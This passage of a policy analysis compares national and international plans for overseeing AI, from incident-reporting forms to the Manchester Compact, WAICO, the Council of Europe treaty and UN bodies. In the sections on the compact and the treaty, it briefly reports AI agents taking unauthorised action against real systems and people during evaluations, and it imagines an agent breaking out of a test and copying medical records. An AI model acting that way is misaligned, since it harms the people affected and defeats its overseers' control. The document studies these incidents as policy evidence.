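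Even if California and Britain also required a report, officials would have trouble combining the three. Sidhu and colleagues compared incident reporting forms and found that the European Commission's has fields for details that identify the product, such as a serial number and software version, while the OECD's has more questions about how people were using the system and how much it could do on its own. The Commission's questions about victims focus on users, whereas the OECD's allow for other people, such as a man who took the wrong dose because his wife had asked the chatbot for him.

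Dates also cause confusion. The Commission asks when an incident ended but does not define the end, which could be the day the company corrected the chatbot or the day the last patient recovered. Officials could also count the same case differently, as one faulty product or as three injured people, a problem Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. Their review proposes a standard reporting template but leaves aligning countries' legal duties to future research.

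Governments would find it harder to resolve confidentiality than to agree on the wording of a form. The OECD framework leaves privacy, intellectual property and security laws in force, so it does not authorize anyone to send a file abroad. California's law on advanced AI does not include foreign authorities among those with whom officials may share incident reports. Removing a patient's age, hospital and date of admission from a report protects the patient's privacy, but it also makes it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same person.

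Authorities could avoid much of this by sharing less information. To recognise the fault in the chatbot, they need its name and version, the date, the type of harm, and the question that produced the dangerous answer, but not the patient's file. The OECD form already has room for these details, including the steps to reproduce an incident, but most of them are optional.

The network's institutes could then ask the chatbot the same question in French and English. Their joint tests suggest that they should repeat the question many times and have people check the answers. UK AISI could do this without special access as long as the faulty version was still on sale, but if the company had already replaced that version, the institute would need the company's help.

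## International oversight in national policy documents

In the earlier example, patients in France, California and Britain suffer the same harm from the same chatbot, and no single authority learns of all three cases. To prevent this, governments would have to agree in advance on who reports such cases and to whom. Many have published plans for cooperating on AI, but the plans differ in legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* points out that a strategy can allocate money without giving anyone an enforceable right, and that companies can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty. The treaties governments have signed and the votes they have cast are therefore as informative as their plans.

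### Seven documents compared

Britain made the newest proposal. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) outlines the compact. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, three days before China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) appeared. A year later, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). This section also covers the EU's *International Digital Strategy* (June 2025), India's *AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) and the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024).

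| Document | What to oversee | Who would do it | Does it bind? | Information to share | Systems already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Advanced models, above all loss of human control | Independent experts, who would check developers | Not yet agreed | Risks and incidents, with governments and the public | Quick incident reports, and the ability to step in |
| America's action plan | National security risks of advanced models, including foreign ones | CAISI and other federal agencies | No | Security threats, mainly within the US | Better incident response, and data on jobs |
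| China's action plan | AI safety risks in general | States, with the UN as main channel | No | Risks, threats and good practice | Regular safety assessments in public services |
| WAICO agreement | Access to AI and its safe development | A council of member states | A treaty, mostly about cooperation | Policy experience, training and research | Not one of its three priorities |
| EU strategy | Digital rules and standards abroad | EU bodies and partner countries | No, but the AI Act does | Regulatory experience | Left to the AI Act |
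| India's guidelines | Harms and risks, mainly under existing laws | Existing regulators and a new coordinating group | No | Incident reports, in a national database | The database would record harm in use |
| African Union strategy | Risks to people, rights and cultures | National authorities, with the Union coordinating | No | Good practice among members | Few details |

Britain and the United States concentrate on the most advanced models, while India and the African Union are more concerned with what AI does in their own societies. China's action plan covers both. None of the seven documents proposes an international inspector who could enter a company or demand its records.

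The plans for sharing information are too vague to bring the three patients' cases together. Burnham wants developers to be "quick to report incidents", but has not yet defined an incident or named the authority that would receive the report. China's action plan supports sharing information on safety risks and threats, without specifying a form or a deadline. The American plan proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can exchange warnings about AI security, which would not cover a wrong dose of heart medicine. India's database could record an Indian patient's injury, but other countries' officials would have no right to see the entry.

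The documents also give less detail on systems in use than on research, skills and testing. China's plan, one of the more specific, calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as healthcare and education. It also suggests exploring ways to trace AI services to their source to prevent misuse. Tracing could help investigators identify the model that gave a dangerous answer, but governments could also use it to identify the person who asked the question.

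### Promises to cooperate

Governments make general promises about AI more readily than they accept duties. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) compares national strategies using eight types of objective, one of which is international collaboration, but listing an aim does not oblige a government to pursue it. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) read 74 national strategies and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each. Supporting research appeared in 71 and ethical use in 68, but fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59, which may explain why governments are reluctant to accept common rules.

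Faveri and Bhasin found that African countries' AI strategies matched the African Union's more closely than national strategies in the EU or the Nordic-Baltic region matched their own regional strategies. The African strategies agreed in areas such as skills, research and data protection. This agreement does not show that the African Union has much influence over its members, because governments with similar needs may write similar plans. Faveri and Bhasin also gave a passing mention the same weight as a funded programme and left out strategies that were not available in English.

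International documents on AI have less in common than their vocabulary suggests. For *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), researchers coded six of 13 such documents by hand, including the EU AI Act and the OECD's AI recommendation. Only 18 of the 75 concepts they identified appeared in all six. Even a shared concept may have little practical effect, since one document may recommend what another requires.

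*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines individual provisions in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

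Almost no evaluation body in the sample had the power to act on its findings, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Reporting duties mostly came from older laws on particular industries. A bank might therefore have to report a failure in its AI system to a financial regulator, while the company that built the model had no duty to report it to anyone.

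### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on the compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. It would rest on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

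The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on the four guardrails, because its members include Britain, the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union. It includes both China, which is not in the network of AI institutes, and the United States, which is not in WAICO. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so its members could easily approve the guardrails and later disagree about what they require.

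Governments could agree to keep AI under "human control" while meaning different things by it. Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape the technology. China's leaders also want AI to remain under human control, but according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. If both governments signed the same commitment, one might use it to justify censorship and the other to require an emergency stop for AI agents.

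Burnham is concerned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. At his request, the UK AI Security Institute published a letter on the growing risks. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that it had found no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These limitations are a good reason to act before a model is released and to monitor it afterwards, because nobody can be sure that the earlier precautions will work.

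Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. A compact that required only developers to report incidents would miss failures like these because they happened during a government's own tests.

Britain can start on part of the plan without other countries' agreement. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A government that cannot afford its own testing staff could benefit a great deal from that offer. The institute would still need developers' consent to access unreleased models, as it does now.

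### Britain's own rules

At home, Britain relies on existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked them to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields and under the laws they already enforce. The medicines regulator therefore deals with AI in medical devices, and the data protection regulator deals with AI that processes personal data. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes Britain as combining a light regulatory approach with a state-backed AI Security Institute.

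This arrangement keeps decisions with officials who know the setting, but a company whose chatbot gives a wrong dose has no general duty to report the error. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham has indicated international principles should come first.

There is a reasonable case for Britain to seek a G20 agreement before legislating at home. Most of the leading developers are American, and they may find it easier to follow one set of rules than to adapt to a British law and then to an international agreement. A small market that acts alone also risks getting new products later than others. But Britain would be in a better position to ask other G20 members for incident reporting if it already required it at home, and waiting for the G20 could leave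 it without that requirement for years. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many domestic gaps without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Incident reporting is a good example, since California and the EU have each made it a duty without an international treaty.

The government is already willing to legislate on cybersecurity, a related subject. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. However, a chatbot company that harmed a hospital's patients would not have to report the harm.

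The bill does not cover government services, although an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November made them an obvious concern. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The government has promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover its own services. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee could help regulators in different fields notice a common fault, though the Prime Minister's Office has not described that as one of its tasks.

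### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the organisation's purposes as international cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. By November it had 38 founding members, according to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China was the first country to do so.

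A council of member states makes decisions for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three priorities: helping countries build AI skills and resources, matching those that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, adds harmonising technical standards. None of these tasks involves inspecting companies or collecting reports of harm.

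WAICO's relationship with the United Nations is ambiguous. China's 2025 action plan named the UN as the main channel for AI governance, yet WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and WAICO could become a useful partner for the UN. It also gives China a forum where the United States has no vote.

Experts disagree about how much the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will influence AI rules. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China does not need WAICO to replace existing institutions. If WAICO trains officials and sets technical standards, he argues, its members may carry China's approach into more influential bodies. Caster's main worry is that this approach favours state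 control of information over human rights.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO so far as mostly a grouping of projects that China was already running with individual countries. The early promises, which include training, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings, fit that description better. Chatham House puts the planned training at about 5,000 places. A further Chinese plan of July 2026 covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But Blablová also expects standards to spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure, so she and Caster disagree less than it first appears.

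The 2025 action plan encourages leading AI countries to build platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. If WAICO adopted this idea, it could become much more important for oversight. An African regulator could then accept a chatbot because officials in China had already tested it, which would save a country with few AI specialists a lot of work. However, the regulator would depend on a Chinese filing process that outsiders cannot inspect, and a test focused on China's banned content might not show whether the chatbot gave safe medical advice in Kiswahili.

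Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. WAICO could therefore help by encouraging stricter tests, especially for models that its members download and run themselves.

Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India stayed out of WAICO, and no EU country was among the 37 members that SESEC listed in August. Some WAICO members also take part in other international AI efforts. Kenya belongs to the network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty before joining WAICO. For smaller countries, joining both WAICO and the network may be the best way to get training from one and test results from the other.

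### A treaty that requires oversight

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further than any of the seven documents because Article 26 obliges each country that ratifies it to create or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, and it must have sufficient powers, expertise and resources.

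The treaty also covers systems already in use. Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring for harmful effects and, where appropriate, testing before first use. For example, testing a benefits chatbot before launch would not be enough. A government would also need some way to notice if the chatbot began giving disabled people worse advice a year later.

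Three limits weaken these duties. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country may choose how to address the risks from other private companies. It excludes activities that protect national security. It also leaves oversight to the countries themselves, which report to a conference of the parties but face no inspections or fines. A government could nominally comply by giving the task to an existing authority with too few staff.

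The treaty also exempts research and development, except for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Unlike the exception in the EU AI Act, this one depends on the possible harm, not on whether the company meant to test in real-world conditions. The treaty could therefore well cover a laboratory test in which an agent broke out and copied people's medical records. An attack that affected only a company's servers would be harder to include.

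The first signatories, including Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU, signed the treaty in September 2024, but a signature alone does not make its duties binding. The Trump administration is unlikely to seek ratification, given its hostility to international AI rules. It is less clear whether Britain will ratify. If it did, it would have to show that its regulators together provide effective oversight. That duty could arise before any G20 agreement and without a general AI law.

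Participation outside Europe has been uneven. Schwab and colleagues found that 11 states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the treaty. Five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy OECD members. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after negotiations had ended. Countries have less reason to accept a treaty they did not help write, and Cameroon has since become a founding member of WAICO.

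### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two institutions with a wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who each year summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can investigate a company or order a change to a model, and military AI is outside their scope.

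The United States opposed the panel anyway. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China's action plan, by contrast, had supported both institutions before the UN created them.

The American objection seems exaggerated because the panel only reviews evidence, though its reports could later influence binding rules. The panel could be especially useful to countries with no AI institute, whose officials would otherwise have to rely on what companies and larger governments tell them. Its main weakness is limited access to information. It can summarise published studies of chatbots giving wrong medical advice, but it cannot make a company disclose how many dangerous answers its chatbot gave last month.

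The White House complained in its AI action plan that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct or standards influenced by Chinese companies. It wanted American diplomats to argue for rules that support innovation and reflect American values. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

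The American government still monitors foreign AI despite this policy. The action plan directed CAISI to evaluate models from rival countries, and the center published tests of China's DeepSeek models in September 2025. The United States also remains in the network of AI institutes. It accepts shared measurement when it can choose the partners and purpose, but it does not accept an international body that might tell it what to do with the results.

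### Who signed at the summits

A series of AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments signed a declaration focused on risks from the most advanced models. In Seoul six months later, companies made voluntary safety commitments and governments agreed to more cooperation between public institutes. Later summits gave more attention to economic benefits and access to AI.

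| Meeting | What it produced | Positions of note |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration on sharing AI's benefits | The United States, China and Britain all signed |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | Launch of WAICO | 29 countries signed at first, while India stayed out |

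The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. The United States objected to the direction of the whole project, and Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain wanted a more specific text on some points. Its government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

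The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but this did not signal a change of policy. The declaration was voluntary, and Kratsios repeated the rejection of global governance at the same summit. Long lists of signatories are weak evidence of oversight, because a government can sign a statement about benefits and trust without giving anyone new power over its companies.

At the New Delhi summit, AI companies voluntarily committed to share anonymised, combined findings on how people use their products, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. This was a smaller result of the summit but may prove more useful, and it is close to what Stein and colleagues asked for in 2024. However, the companies can decide what to include, and governments would still need to link the findings to employment records.

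### Common rules, common measurement or national freedom

Governments disagree mainly about how much they should decide together. They could adopt common rules, agree only on how to measure AI, or keep complete freedom to act alone.

The best argument for common rules is that the same model can cause harm in many countries at once, while each authority controls only its own market. A company that must correct a fault in France may leave it uncorrected elsewhere. Some experts expect strict EU rules to solve this by spreading on their own, as happened with data protection. In their review of the debate, Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda's argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself. Maintaining a different model for each market would be expensive, so signatories would probably apply these measures everywhere.

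Christoph, whom they also cite, is more doubtful. A developer can sell the same model worldwide but give detailed documents only to Europeans, because the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Both arguments can be right about different duties. If the EU made a company retrain its chatbot to give safer medical advice, patients in Britain would probably benefit, but British officials would not receive the injury reports that the company had to file in the EU. Monitoring after release consists largely of reports and records, so it is less likely than model safety to spread without an agreement.

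However, common rules are very hard to negotiate. Chatham House researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues think meaningful global coordination will remain blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, rival powers refuse binding commitments and international institutions have no enforcement power. They expect this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis. The agent break-ins of July 2026 give their view some support, since Burnham proposed the compact four months later. But the EU and California responded with their own laws rather than through a joint procedure.

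Common measurement requires less of governments than common rules. Two countries can use the same test for dangerous medical advice even if one bans a chatbot that fails and the other only publishes the score. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which examined 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperating in particular fields instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles. Successful projects could then build trust for others. Voluntary tests may also become standards that customers and insurers expect companies to meet.

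The weakness of this approach is that most evaluation bodies can only publish their results. Measurement alone works best when the developer is willing to correct a fault, or when at least one member of the group can require it to.

Supporters of national freedom reply that people in different countries want different things from AI, and that voters should be able to remove the officials who decide. A common rule negotiated with authoritarian governments might also justify censorship, a concern close to Caster's about WAICO. National laws also let governments experiment. If California's reporting law misses most incidents, other governments can learn from it and write a better one, whereas a treaty with the same mistake would take years to amend.

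Yet one country's freedom of action can reduce another's. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers around the world lost access within hours, and their governments had no part in the decision. Blablová suggests that such abrupt changes could make China look like the more predictable partner. Smaller countries have the most to lose, because they can't build equivalent models or force the developers of existing ones to answer their questions.

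More governments might accept a narrow duty to notify than a general treaty. A company that had to report a serious incident to one participating country would send the same basic facts to the others. Each government could still ban the product, test it or do nothing. Burnham's second guardrail could become such a duty if the G20 agreed on what counts as an incident. But the United States would have to accept an obligation on its own companies, and China would have to share information that it now keeps from the public.
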